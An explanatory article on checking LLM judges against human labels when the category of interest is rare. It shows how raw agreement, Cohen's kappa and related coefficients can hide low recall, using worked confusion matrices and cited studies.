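# Testing Model Judges on Rare Categories: Why Agreement with Human Labels Can Mislead

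## How a model judge is checked against human labels

A model judge is a language model that labels or scores the output of other models. Researchers and AI companies use judges in evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. The tested model responds to a set of prompts, and the judge labels each response as correct or incorrect, labels whether it breaks a content policy, or scores how well it meets some other criterion. The practice is also called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model) or "autograding".

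Model judges make mistakes, so careful evaluators check them against human labels. They have people and the judge label the same sample of responses, then count how often the two agree. If agreement is high, they usually trust the judge to label the rest. But high agreement is weak evidence that the judge can detect a rare category, because the judge can agree with people on almost every response and still miss most of the few that belong to that category. In a safety evaluation, those few are often the responses the test is meant to find.

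### What judges do, and what rests on them

The simplest verdict is binary, such as pass or fail, or safe or unsafe. Many evaluations break a complicated judgement into binary verdicts, one for each criterion in a scoring guide, or rubric. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a survey of 24 papers on judges, describes several other forms. Some judges compare two responses and pick the better one or declare a tie. Others give a grade, say from 1 to 5, or a score on a continuous scale. A judge may also be allowed to reply that a response contains too little information to assess.

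One response can receive several labels. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, tested how models handle conflicting or quoted instructions, and had a judge label each output separately for task success, policy compliance, safety risk, type of risk, refusal and the cause of any failure. Scores can also be converted into categories. The judges in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) rate from 1 to 10 how much a model voices awareness that it is being tested. To count "aware" transcripts, an evaluator would have to choose a cut-off score, and the count would depend on that choice.

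Evaluators use model judges mainly because there are too many responses to label by hand. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when a user disagrees with them, used a judge for its full set of responses for this reason. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of nine countries and the European Union, gives consistency as a second advantage in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, since the same grading can apply to every model under comparison. The network also tells evaluators to validate a judge against human judgements on a representative sample.

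Many papers that use a model judge do not report checking it against human labels. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation (such as summaries, translations and dialogue) from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 679 papers that used a judge, 254 reported comparing it with people. Fewer than 1% of papers used a judge before 2023. In 2025, 46% used a judge, 43% used human evaluation, and only 16% reported a comparison between judge and people. These are academic papers, so the figures may not hold for safety testing inside AI companies.

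The companies do rely on judges, though. OpenAI used language models to grade GPT-5's responses in tests of disallowed content, according to the system card, the safety document published with the model. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, describes how evaluators take the share of responses that the judge puts in a category, such as passed tasks or policy violations, and compare that share between models. The comparison informs assessments of capability and decisions about release.

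### The usual validation

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) describe the standard procedure. Evaluators collect several human ratings for each item in a sample, merge them into one "gold" label per item, and measure how well the judge agrees with the human raters. The human labels used as the standard are called reference labels. Collot and colleagues call the labeled sample a golden set.

Studies differ in how many people label each item and how they combine the labels. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, one expert labelled 320 responses, and a second labelled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's answers. *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models keep to the norms of research integrity, used the majority decision of three annotators on a sample of 1,000 responses. The way labels are combined affects the measured agreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM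 and Human Annotation* (2026) compared the same model labels with those of individual human coders and then with the majority vote of three coders. Agreement with the majority vote was higher by an average of 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Papers typically report one agreement figure, sometimes with a coefficient. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, is a typical small case. Six annotators labelled whether each of 90 responses showed a stated violation, with two annotators per response. The judge agreed with the annotators in 86.7% of the 180 comparisons. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.71. The annotators agreed with each other in 88.9% of cases, with a kappa of 0.76. *EUDAIMONIA* concludes that the judge is about as consistent with people as people are with one another.

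A judge's agreement with humans is commonly compared with the humans' agreement with each other, and a judge can match the human level even when both are quite low. On one difficult label in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, kappa was 0.52 between judge and expert and 0.54 between the two experts, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in the label. Agreement also tends to be lower on scales with more levels. The judges in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) matched the merged human label on 89% of items for whether a model had memorised its answer, and on 92% for whether the answer was valid. For a structure score with five levels, exact agreement was only 66.7%, but the judge was within one level of the human score on 98.5% of the 135 items.

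### The confusion matrix

Any such percentage for a judge that sorts responses into categories comes from a table of counts called the confusion matrix. The table shows how often the judge gave each label to responses in each reference class.

Suppose people label 1,000 of a model's responses and find 50 unsafe. A model judge, Judge A, labels the same responses. It flags 10 of the 50 unsafe ones and wrongly flags 10 of the 950 safe ones.

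| | Judge A: unsafe | Judge A: safe | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reference: unsafe | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Reference: safe | 10 | 940 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The evaluator is looking for unsafe responses, so "unsafe" is the positive class. The 10 unsafe responses that judge A flags are true positives, and the 40 it does not flag are false negatives. The 10 safe responses it flags are false positives, and the other 940 are true negatives. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) uses the same convention but calls false positives "false alarms" and false negatives "missed risks".

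All the rates in this subject come from dividing one part of the table by another.

| Rate | Calculation | Judge A |
|---|---|---:|
| Prevalence | unsafe responses ÷ all responses | 50/1,000 = 5% |
| Recall | unsafe responses flagged ÷ all unsafe responses | 10/50 = 20% |
| Precision | unsafe responses flagged ÷ all responses flagged | 10/20 = 50% |
| False-alarm rate | safe responses flagged ÷ all safe responses | 10/950 ≈ 1.1% |
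| Specificity | safe responses passed as safe ÷ all safe responses | 940/950 ≈ 98.9% |
| Raw agreement | responses with the same label from both ÷ all responses | 950/1,000 = 95% |

Recall is also called "sensitivity" or "recovery", and raw agreement is the same as accuracy. Specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate.

Prevalence depends on the sample, not the judge, and it can differ considerably between the prompts and responses in the same conversations. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), people made 5,000 labelling decisions about prompts and 5,000 about the responses to them, each about one category of harm. They chose "harmful" in 17.1% of the prompt decisions and 2.9% of the response decisions.

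Recall and precision both divide the 10 true positives by a total, but the totals differ. Recall divides by the total of the matrix's top row, which gives the share of unsafe responses that the judge caught. Precision uses the total of the left-hand column, so it is the share of flagged responses that are really unsafe. A judge that flags only the most blatant cases can have high precision and low recall, and one that flags nearly everything will have the opposite. Precision is also easy to confuse with the false-alarm rate, which is the share of safe responses that the judge flags. Judge A flags only about 1% of safe responses, but half of its flags are wrong because there are so many more safe responses than unsafe ones.

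*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) studied AI agents that keep a memory of earlier tasks, and checked its judge against human labels on 855 items. In one of its matrices, people had labelled 83 items unsafe and 772 safe. The judge flagged 79 of the unsafe items and 35 of the safe ones, which gives a recall of 95% and a precision of 69%. Raw agreement was 95.4%, almost the same as judge A's, even though nearly all of this judge's errors were false alarms.

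### Which class counts as positive

Recall and precision both depend on which class is treated as positive. From here on, the positive class is always the rare one, which the evaluator hopes to catch. Some papers do the reverse. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, take "correct" as the positive label, so their "sensitivity" is the share of correct answers that the judge marks correct, and a judge that lets wrong answers through has low specificity. Rao and Callison-Burch likewise treat a criterion that a response meets as the positive case. In its system cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.6, OpenAI measures disallowed content with "not_unsafe", which counts the responses that stay within policy.

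Choosing "safe" as the positive class changes Judge A's recall to 940/950, or 98.9%, and its precision to 940/980, or 95.9%, although the judge and the data are the same. Collot and colleagues explain that swapping the classes exchanges sensitivity and specificity but replaces precision with a different quantity, the share of the judge's negative verdicts that are right. Readers therefore need to know which class is positive to interpret a reported recall of 0.99.

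### Rare classes in safety evaluation

"Unsafe" in the example could mean several things, such as a policy violation, where a response breaks the developer's content rules, or harmful compliance, where the model goes along with a request it should have refused. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) has its judges label refusal and unsafe compliance separately, which makes sense because a model can fail to refuse and still produce nothing harmful. For that study, two people labelled 185 responses to harmful requests without seeing the models' names or the judges' labels. On unsafe compliance, the two model judges matched the final human labels for 178 and 177 responses. Each judge missed one unsafe response, and the remaining errors were false alarms.

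A rare class need not be dangerous in itself. Reynolds ran 18 test items on three models, which gave 54 outputs, and labelled 36 of them full successes and 11 partial successes. An evaluation that leaves out partial success can't separate a model that half-did the task from one that did it, so it will misdescribe what the model can do. Of the same 54 outputs, 7 broke the policy in force and 11 carried a safety risk. At 13% to 20% of the outputs, these classes are far more common than harmful responses usually are, but a sample this small still leaves only 7 to 11 cases of each on which to test a judge.

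Task success here has more than two possible labels, so the matrix needs more rows and columns. An evaluator can still calculate the same rates for each label. To find the recall of partial success, the evaluator treats "partial" as the positive class and all other labels as negative.

Reynolds calls the judge's success on such cases "minority-label recovery", but in research on annotation, "minority label" can also mean the label given by annotators who disagree with most of their colleagues. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) uses "minority" in this second sense when it argues that majority voting silences dissenting perspectives, particularly on toxicity and safety, where people's judgements differ with their experience. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a test of whether a judge can replace a human annotator, simulated a larger and a smaller group of annotators, each with its own correct label for every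 item. A judge that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool.

Disagreement among annotators raises the question of whose view a judge reproduces, and it can occur in a category of any size. Rarity, the concern here, is a separate problem. Annotators may all agree that a response belongs to a class that makes up 1% of the sample, yet split two to one over a response in the most common class. The two problems overlap when annotators disagree about which responses belong in the rare class, because a majority vote can then remove some of its few members from the reference labels before the judge reads anything.

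## Why raw agreement stays high when a rare class is missed

In the example above, Judge A missed 40 of the 50 unsafe responses but still agreed with the human labels on 95% of the sample. Unsafe responses make up so little of the sample that a judge's performance on them hardly affects overall agreement.

### Agreement as a weighted average

A judge agrees with the reference labels when it flags an unsafe response or passes a safe one. Correctly flagged responses make up a share of the sample equal to prevalence times recall. Correctly passed responses make up the share of safe responses times specificity. Adding them gives:

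raw agreement = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, derive the same equation for tests that detect a disease. For judge A, it gives 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.989, or about 0.01 + 0.94. Unsafe responses contribute only one of the 95 percentage points of agreement, and would contribute only five if the judge caught all of them.

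At 5% prevalence, a ten-point fall in recall lowers agreement by half a point, or one response in a validation sample of 200. An equal fall in specificity lowers agreement by 9.5 points. The gap is wider at 1% prevalence, where the same fall in recall lowers agreement by a tenth of a point.

The same equation explains why an agreement figure from one sample may not hold in another. Grunau and Linn describe an exercise test for coronary disease that detects about 60% of people who have the disease and clears about 91% of those who don't. Its accuracy is about 89% among patients of whom 5% have the disease, 76% where half have it and 63% where 90% do. The test detects the disease equally well in all three groups, but its accuracy is higher where fewer patients have the disease.

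### Three judges with the same agreement

Suppose two more judges label the same 1,000 responses. A constant judge, which always gives the most common label, marks every response safe. Judge B flags far more responses than judge A. It catches 45 of the 50 unsafe responses but also flags 45 safe ones.

| | Constant judge | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsafe responses flagged (of 50) | 0 | 10 | 45 |
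| Safe responses flagged (of 950) | 0 | 10 | 45 |
| Labels that match the reference | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| Raw agreement | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Recall | 0% | 20% | 90% |
| Specificity | 100% | 98.9% | 95.3% |

An evaluator who saw only the agreement figures would have no reason to prefer one judge over another. But a team that reviewed the 90 responses judge B flagged would find 45 of the 50 unsafe ones, while a team relying on the constant judge would find none.

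The constant judge never flags anything, so it is right about every safe response and wrong about every unsafe one, and its agreement is one minus the prevalence of unsafe responses. Another judge gains one match over the constant judge for each unsafe response it flags and loses one for each false alarm, so it scores higher only if its precision is above 50%. Judges A and B both have a precision of exactly 50%, so they tie with the constant judge. A judge that caught all 50 unsafe responses but raised 60 false alarms would score 94%, below the constant judge's 95%.

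The problem predates language models. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes a tornado forecasting experiment that J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published in 1884. Of his 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% were correct. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that predicting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. Finley had correctly predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes, but his 72 false alarms lowered his score by more than those 28 hits raised it. Gilbert objected that Finley's method treated the rare event and the common one as equally hard to forecast.

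In machine learning this is known as the accuracy paradox, which *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) illustrates with the same 95% figure. Researchers still overlook the baseline of always choosing the majority class. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) mentions several papers whose proposed methods were less accurate than this baseline. An accuracy of 97% may look fine to a reader who doesn't know that the baseline would score 99%. Collot and colleagues warn of the same problem in choosing judges, because the labelled samples in safety evaluations are often heavily imbalanced.

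A report can avoid that mistake by printing the constant judge's score next to the real judge's, as Reynolds does. On the safety-risk label, the real judge agreed with the human labels on 72.2% of outputs, while a constant judge would have agreed on 79.6%. The real judge matched the human label on none of the 11 outputs that carried a risk. These figures are rough, because there were few outputs and only one human labeller, but the comparison with the constant judge shows that 72.2% is a poor result. Cohen's kappa also helps prevent this mistake, though it has other problems.

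### What agreement does guarantee

High agreement is not always empty. If it is high enough relative to the prevalence, it puts a floor under recall.

Every missed unsafe response is a disagreement, so the judge can't have missed more unsafe responses than it has disagreements in total. As a share of the sample, disagreements are one minus the agreement, and unsafe responses are the prevalence. The share of unsafe responses that the judge missed is therefore at most the first figure divided by the second, which gives:

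recall ≥ 1 − (1 − raw agreement) ÷ prevalence

At 95% agreement and 5% prevalence, the formula gives a minimum recall of zero. The 50 disagreements could be the 50 unsafe responses, as they are for the constant judge, or they could all be false alarms from a judge with perfect recall. At 99% agreement there are only 10 disagreements, so the judge must have caught at least 40 of the 50 unsafe responses, a recall of at least 80%. The table gives the minimum recall for other cases, with zero wherever the formula gives a negative number.

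| Raw agreement | 1% prevalence | 5% prevalence | 20% prevalence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 95% | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| 99% | 0% | 80% | 95% |
| 99.5% | 50% | 90% | 97.5% |

These are worst cases, in which every disagreement is a miss, and a real judge may do much better. But to show that it does, the evaluator has to count the misses among the disagreements, and with that count they can calculate recall directly.

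Agreement alone can guarantee high recall on a rare class only if it is nearly perfect. To guarantee 90% recall, a judge needs 99.5% agreement when the class makes up 5% of cases and 99.9% when it makes up 1%. Human annotators often agree with each other far less than that; in *EUDAIMONIA*, agreement was 88.9%. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, people chose "harmful" in 2.9% of their decisions about responses, so a judge that missed every harmful case could still agree with 97.1% of those decisions.

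deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proves a closely related result about audits of AI systems. Suppose an auditor approves any system whose overall failure rate is below some limit. A system can meet that condition while it fails a small subgroup much more often, provided the subgroup's share of all cases is below

(limit − failure rate elsewhere) ÷ (failure rate in the subgroup − failure rate elsewhere)

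The result carries over to judges if a wrong label counts as a failure and the rare class is the subgroup. If the limit is 5% errors, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe responses and misses 80% of unsafe ones stays within it as long as unsafe responses make up less than about 5.1% of the sample. If they make up less than about 4%, the judge can miss all of them and still stay within the limit.

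### Fourteen judges and 366 student programs

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in real judges. Fourteen language models each corrected 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had submitted for 69 assignments, and wrote feedback on particular lines of code. The same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid or invalid. Each judge received the assignment, the student's code, the corrected version, the test results and one worked example, and had to list the student's mistakes before assessing the feedback.

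Human experts labelled all the feedback from six of the models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen Coder Plus and DeepSeek V2.5. They found 453 of the 5,973 pieces invalid, or about 7.6%. Most of these made an incorrect suggestion, and 91 referred to code that did not exist in the student's program. A judge that called every piece valid would have agreed with the experts on 92.4% of the feedback.

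Most of the judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this "agreeableness bias", and they report the recall of invalid feedback as the "true negative rate" because they treat "valid" as the positive class. A judge at exactly 96% and 25% would miss three quarters of the invalid feedback but still agree with the experts on about 90.6% of all feedback, which is lower than the constant judge's score.

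Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, with the highest recall of invalid feedback (53.5%) and the lowest recall of valid feedback (83.8%). By the same arithmetic, its agreement would be about 81.5%, nine points below that of the judge with 96% recall of valid feedback and 25% recall of invalid feedback. An evaluator who chose by agreement would therefore reject the judge that caught the most invalid feedback. That might be the right choice, since at these rates Gemini would catch about 242 invalid pieces among all 5,973 but reject nearly 900 valid ones. Whether the extra catches justify the extra false alarms depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, and raw agreement treats both kinds as equally bad.

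A model's general reputation was little help in choosing a judge either. Elo ratings summarise head-to-head comparisons in which people pick the better of two models' answers. When Jain and colleagues plotted these ratings against each model's recall of invalid feedback, some highly rated models were poor at catching errors. The team's project page, AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, states more bluntly that a high Elo rating does not predict good judgement. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the ratings reflect how much people like a model's own answers.

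### Voting among the judges

Single judges miss much of the invalid feedback, and combining them did not solve the problem. Jain and colleagues counted feedback as valid if at least 8 of the 14 judges called it valid, and this majority rule caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback.

Majority voting works well when judges make different mistakes, because the others can outvote the one that is wrong, but these judges often made the same mistakes. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges, and only 2% was caught by all 14. Using several votes from one model is unlikely to help much more. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated the correlation between jurors' errors in juries of that kind at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models, where 1 means that the jurors always err together.

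Jain and colleagues did better with a "minority veto", which rejects feedback if at least 4 of the 14 judges call it invalid. Recall of invalid feedback rose to 30.9%, while recall of valid feedback was 95.5%. The veto was also less sensitive to missing votes. Initially, 9.7% of the judges' labels were unusable, mostly because of formatting errors. Under the majority rule, these missing votes could leave good feedback short of the eight "valid" votes it needed, whereas a veto required four explicit "invalid" votes.

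The team mainly wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. For the six models with human labels, the worst single judge's estimates were off by up to 17.6 percentage points. The majority rule reduced the largest error to 14.8 points, and to 4.8 once the researchers repaired most of the missing labels. With the veto, the largest error was 2.8 points, or 4.4 in a test on held-out data. The researchers used human labels to help choose the four-vote threshold, so another task might need a different one.

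A veto that misses 69% of invalid feedback can still estimate the share of valid feedback well because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out. At its error rates, it would accept about 313 invalid pieces and reject 248 valid ones across the full set, so its estimate is only about one percentage point too high. Jain and colleagues reduced the error further with a statistical correction based on human labels, but this correction does not identify which pieces of feedback the judges got wrong.

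### Newer models on a different task

The study covers one task, and most of its judge models date from 2024 and 2025. Jain and colleagues expect the same weakness in other domains but did not test for it. The prompt described the feedback as a teaching assistant's, which may have made the judges more likely to accept it.

Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, found a similar pattern when Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna checked the items of a benchmark rather than another model's output. The benchmark, BLiMP, consists of pairs of English sentences in which one sentence is meant to be more acceptable than the other. About 20 people had judged each of 348 pairs. The rare class is the 19 doubtful pairs for which at most half of those people chose the sentence marked as acceptable in the benchmark.

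When the models had to choose the better sentence in each pair, they agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, compared with 93.4% for a panel of five people. But the models identified only 9% to 20% of the doubtful pairs, and a majority vote of the three models identified 11%, while a single person identified 47%.

Tang and Qu also had the models rate every sentence separately, from 1 to 5. Recall rose to between 38% and 52%, but there were many more false alarms. Agreement fell to between 81% and 90%, so every model scored worse on agreement with the method that caught more doubtful pairs. Nineteen pairs are too few for precise estimates, but the same thing happened on a Quebec French benchmark with 112 doubtful pairs out of 1,693. Choosing between sentences gave a recall of 38% to 46% and agreement of 90% to 92%, while separate ratings gave a recall of 68% to 75% and agreement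 of 74% to 79%.

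## What Cohen's kappa and similar coefficients correct, and what they leave hidden

Two labellers who never read the responses would still agree on some of them by chance, and on most of them if both nearly always chose the same label. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far agreement rises above this chance level. The three judges in the example above all agree with the human labels on 95% of responses, but the constant judge has a kappa of 0, judge A about 0.26 and judge B about 0.62.

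Kappa therefore indicates much better than raw agreement whether a judge detects a rare class. But kappa also depends on the make-up of the sample, and with several classes it can stay close to 1 even if the judge misses one of them completely.

### How the correction works

Moons and Vandervieren (2023), in *Measuring Agreement Among Several Raters Classifying Subjects into One-or-More (Hierarchical) Nominal Categories*, give Cohen's formula:

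kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement, or raw agreement, is the share of items on which the judge and reference match. Expected agreement is the share on which they would match if each kept its actual label frequencies but assigned labels without regard to the item. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

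Judge A labels 2% of responses unsafe, while 5% are unsafe in the reference labels. By chance, the two sets of labels would agree on "unsafe" for 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%, of responses and on "safe" for 0.98 × 0.95, or 93.1%, so expected agreement is 93.2%. Judge A's observed agreement of 95% is only 1.8 points higher, out of a possible 6.8, which gives a kappa of about 0.26.

| | Constant judge | Judge A | Judge B |
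|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of responses flagged | 0% | 2% | 9% |
| Observed agreement | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Expected agreement | 95% | 93.2% | 86.9% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.26 | 0.62 |

A judge that gives every item the same label has a kappa of zero at any prevalence, because its observed agreement always equals the agreement expected by chance. Finley's tornado forecasts have a kappa of about 0.36, while predicting "no tornado" every time has a kappa of 0, even though the constant forecast was right more often.

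Correcting for chance can reverse the order of results in real validations too. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of how well models clarify loosely stated problems in computational science, compared a judge with human raters on 80 cases. Agreement was 83.8% (kappa 0.20) on memory consistency and 71.2% (kappa 0.47) on whether a resolution was grounded in the conversation. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement on the first measure and 46% on the second. The 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.20 ran from 0.00 to 0.46, so 80 cases were too few to show that the judge did better than chance on memory consistency.

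### The same judge at different prevalences

Even if a judge catches 90% of unsafe responses and passes 95% of safe ones in every sample, its kappa depends heavily on how common unsafe responses are.

| | 50% prevalence | 5% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Raw agreement | 92.5% | 94.75% | 94.95% |
| Expected agreement | 50% | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Kappa | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Precision | 94.7% | 48.6% | 15.4% |

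Raw agreement rises slightly from left to right, while kappa falls by more than two thirds. An evaluator who tested one judge on a balanced sample and another on a sample with 1% unsafe responses could easily prefer the worse judge because its kappa was higher.

In the extreme case where all the reference labels are the same, kappa is useless. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, describe this problem in RewardBench, a benchmark in which each item pairs a better response with a worse one. The standard way of loading the data always puts the better response first, so the correct answer is always "A" and every judge gets a kappa of zero, however often it is right. When Norman and colleagues randomised the order, the kappas of the 21 judges ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

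### The kappa paradox

In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti drew attention to what statisticians now call the kappa paradoxes. In the best-known one, agreement is high but kappa is low. If half the responses are unsafe, 95% agreement always gives a kappa of 0.90. If 5% are unsafe, as in the running example, 95% agreement can give any kappa from 0 to 0.64. Kappa is highest when the judge catches all 50 unsafe responses and wrongly flags 50 safe ones.

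*On Marginal Dependencies of the 2 × 2 Kappa* describes a second paradox. When two pairs of observers agree equally often, the pair with more similar label frequencies can have the lower kappa. Suppose a judge flags 50 of the 1,000 responses, as many as the people did, but only 25 of them correctly. It agrees with the reference on 95% of responses and has a kappa of 0.47. Judge B, which flags 90, has the same agreement but a kappa of 0.62. The lower kappa is reasonable here because the judge that flags 50 misses half of the unsafe responses.

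Researchers disagree about whether kappa's dependence on prevalence is a defect. In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008), the statistician Kilem Gwet treats the paradoxes as limitations of kappa and offers a replacement called AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* takes the same side, calling it highly contradictory that two raters can agree on nearly every patient and still have a low kappa because the illness is rare.

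Moons and Vandervieren report a deeper objection from Gwet, about what "chance" means. Kappa calculates expected agreement from all the ratings, as if the raters had assigned every one at random. But a labeller who reads 950 harmless responses and marks them safe did not assign all 950 labels at random. On this view, kappa subtracts a lot of agreement that isn't due to chance.

Moons and Vandervieren quote an opposing view from Helena Kraemer and colleagues, who argued in 2002 that high reliability is very difficult to achieve for any measure in a very homogeneous population. A reliable measure has to tell subjects apart. If 990 of 1,000 responses are safe, even a small error rate on those 990 can produce more false flags than there are unsafe responses to find. The judge in the table above would flag nine of the ten unsafe responses, along with about 50 safe ones. Only about 15% of its flags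 would be right, and its kappa of 0.25 reflects that weakness.

For an evaluation meant to find rare responses, Kraemer's argument seems stronger. A sample with few unsafe responses contains little evidence that a judge can recognise them, and a coefficient that hid this would be misleading. Gwet's side is right that kappa mixes the quality of the judge with the composition of the sample, which makes kappas from different samples hard to compare. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa*, a teaching page from the University at Buffalo, suggests balancing positive and negative cases when planning a reliability study. That makes kappa easier to interpret, but a kappa of 0.85 from a balanced sample would not show that most of the judge's flags will be wrong when it labels data in which only 1% of responses are unsafe.

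### Coefficients that remove the paradox

Prevalence-adjusted kappa (PABAK) fixes expected agreement at one half for two labels, regardless of how often the raters used each one. The formula then reduces to twice the raw agreement minus one. All three judges in the running example score 0.90, including the one that never flags anything. PABAK only rescales raw agreement, so it adds no information.

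Gwet's AC1 keeps the form of kappa but calculates expected agreement differently. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives the formula, which for two labels comes to

expected agreement = 2 × m × (1 − m)

where m is the average of the two sides' rates of choosing "unsafe". This never exceeds 0.5, and it shrinks towards zero as the class gets rarer. The constant judge has an m of 2.5%, so its expected agreement is only 4.9%, where Cohen's formula gives 95%. With so little to subtract, AC1 stays close to raw agreement.

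| | Constant judge | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recall | 0% | 20% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.03 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.947 | 0.946 | 0.943 |

AC1 ranks the three judges in the reverse order of their recall. The differences are tiny but systematic. Among judges with the same agreement and a rare positive class, one that flags more responses has a higher m, a higher expected agreement and therefore a lower AC1. AC1 is a worse choice than kappa for validating a judge on a rare class, because it gives its highest score to the judge that finds no positives, although Xie (2013) argues that it is a better choice for measuring agreement between two raters. As the radiology review points out, the usual verbal grades for kappa, such as "substantial", also don't carry over to AC1.

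Krippendorff's alpha, also in the table, behaves much like kappa. It compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected from the pooled human and judge labels. It also works with more than two raters and with ordered scales. The constant judge gets a slightly negative alpha because pooling the labels treats the difference in flagging rates as disagreement.

Some current work on judges reports AC1 and prevalence-adjusted kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026), which studies whether judges prefer answers that merely display citations, reports both coefficients for its human annotators. It omits Cohen's kappa because that coefficient drops sharply on skewed labels. In one check, two annotators compared 200 pairs of answers meant to differ only in presentation. They agreed on 92% of the pairs, which gave a prevalence-adjusted kappa of 0.84 and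 an AC1 of 0.918.

However, both annotators called the pair equivalent in 183 of the 184 cases where they agreed. If the 16 disagreements were all between "equivalent" and another label, Cohen's kappa would be only about 0.1. The check was meant to confirm that the pairs were equivalent, and 183 out of 200 is good evidence for that. But the AC1 of 0.918 is no evidence that the annotators could recognise a pair that was *not* equivalent, because they agreed on only one such pair.

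### Several classes, or several criteria

The examples so far have had two labels. With three or more, kappa penalizes a judge less for ignoring a rare class. Suppose people sort 1,000 outputs into 600 successes, 370 failures and 30 partial successes. A judge labels every success and failure correctly but calls all the partial successes failures.

| | Judge: success | Judge: failure | Judge: partial | Total |
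|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reference: success | 600 | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| Reference: failure | 0 | 370 | 0 | 370 |
| Reference: partial | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 0 | 1,000 |

Observed agreement is 97%. Expected agreement is 0.60 × 0.60 + 0.37 × 0.40, or 50.8%, because the partial successes add nothing to it. Kappa is therefore 0.94, which most readers would consider near-perfect, although the judge's recall on partial success is zero. The two large classes differ enough that a judge can get a kappa this high just by telling them apart. Balanced accuracy, the plain average of the three recalls, is 67%.

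Calculating kappa for one label at a time reveals the failure. With "partial" as the positive class and the other two labels merged, this judge always gives the same label, so its kappa is 0. *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) says more generally that a single summary can't answer every question about a reliability study, and suggests conditioning the statistic on the category of interest.

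A similar problem can arise when an evaluator pools a judge's verdicts on several yes-or-no criteria. Suppose two criteria are each applied to 100 responses, and people answer "yes" 90 times on the first and 10 times on the second. A judge that always answers "yes" to the first and "no" to the second has a kappa of zero on each criterion. When the verdicts are pooled, the people and the judge each answer "yes" half the time and agree on 90% of verdicts, so kappa is 0.80. The pooled kappa is high because the judge always gives the more common answer to each question, even though its answers don't depend on the responses.

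Rao and Callison-Burch therefore treat pooled kappa and the average of the separate kappas as estimates of different quantities. Moons and Vandervieren point out that the average is undefined if neither rater ever uses one of the categories, because expected agreement for that category is 1 and its kappa is undefined. Some researchers avoid this by averaging the observed and expected agreements before they calculate kappa, but this counts an unused category as one of perfect agreement.

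### Misses, false alarms and the phi coefficient

Judge B, which has high recall but many false alarms, has a kappa of 0.62. Another judge, C, could have the same kappa to three decimal places while catching only 23 of the 50 unsafe responses and raising no false alarms. C's recall is 46%, about half of B's, but its raw agreement is higher, at 97.3%. An evaluator who needs to find unsafe responses would probably choose B, and one who wants every flag to be reliable would choose C, but kappa gives neither evaluator a basis for choosing.

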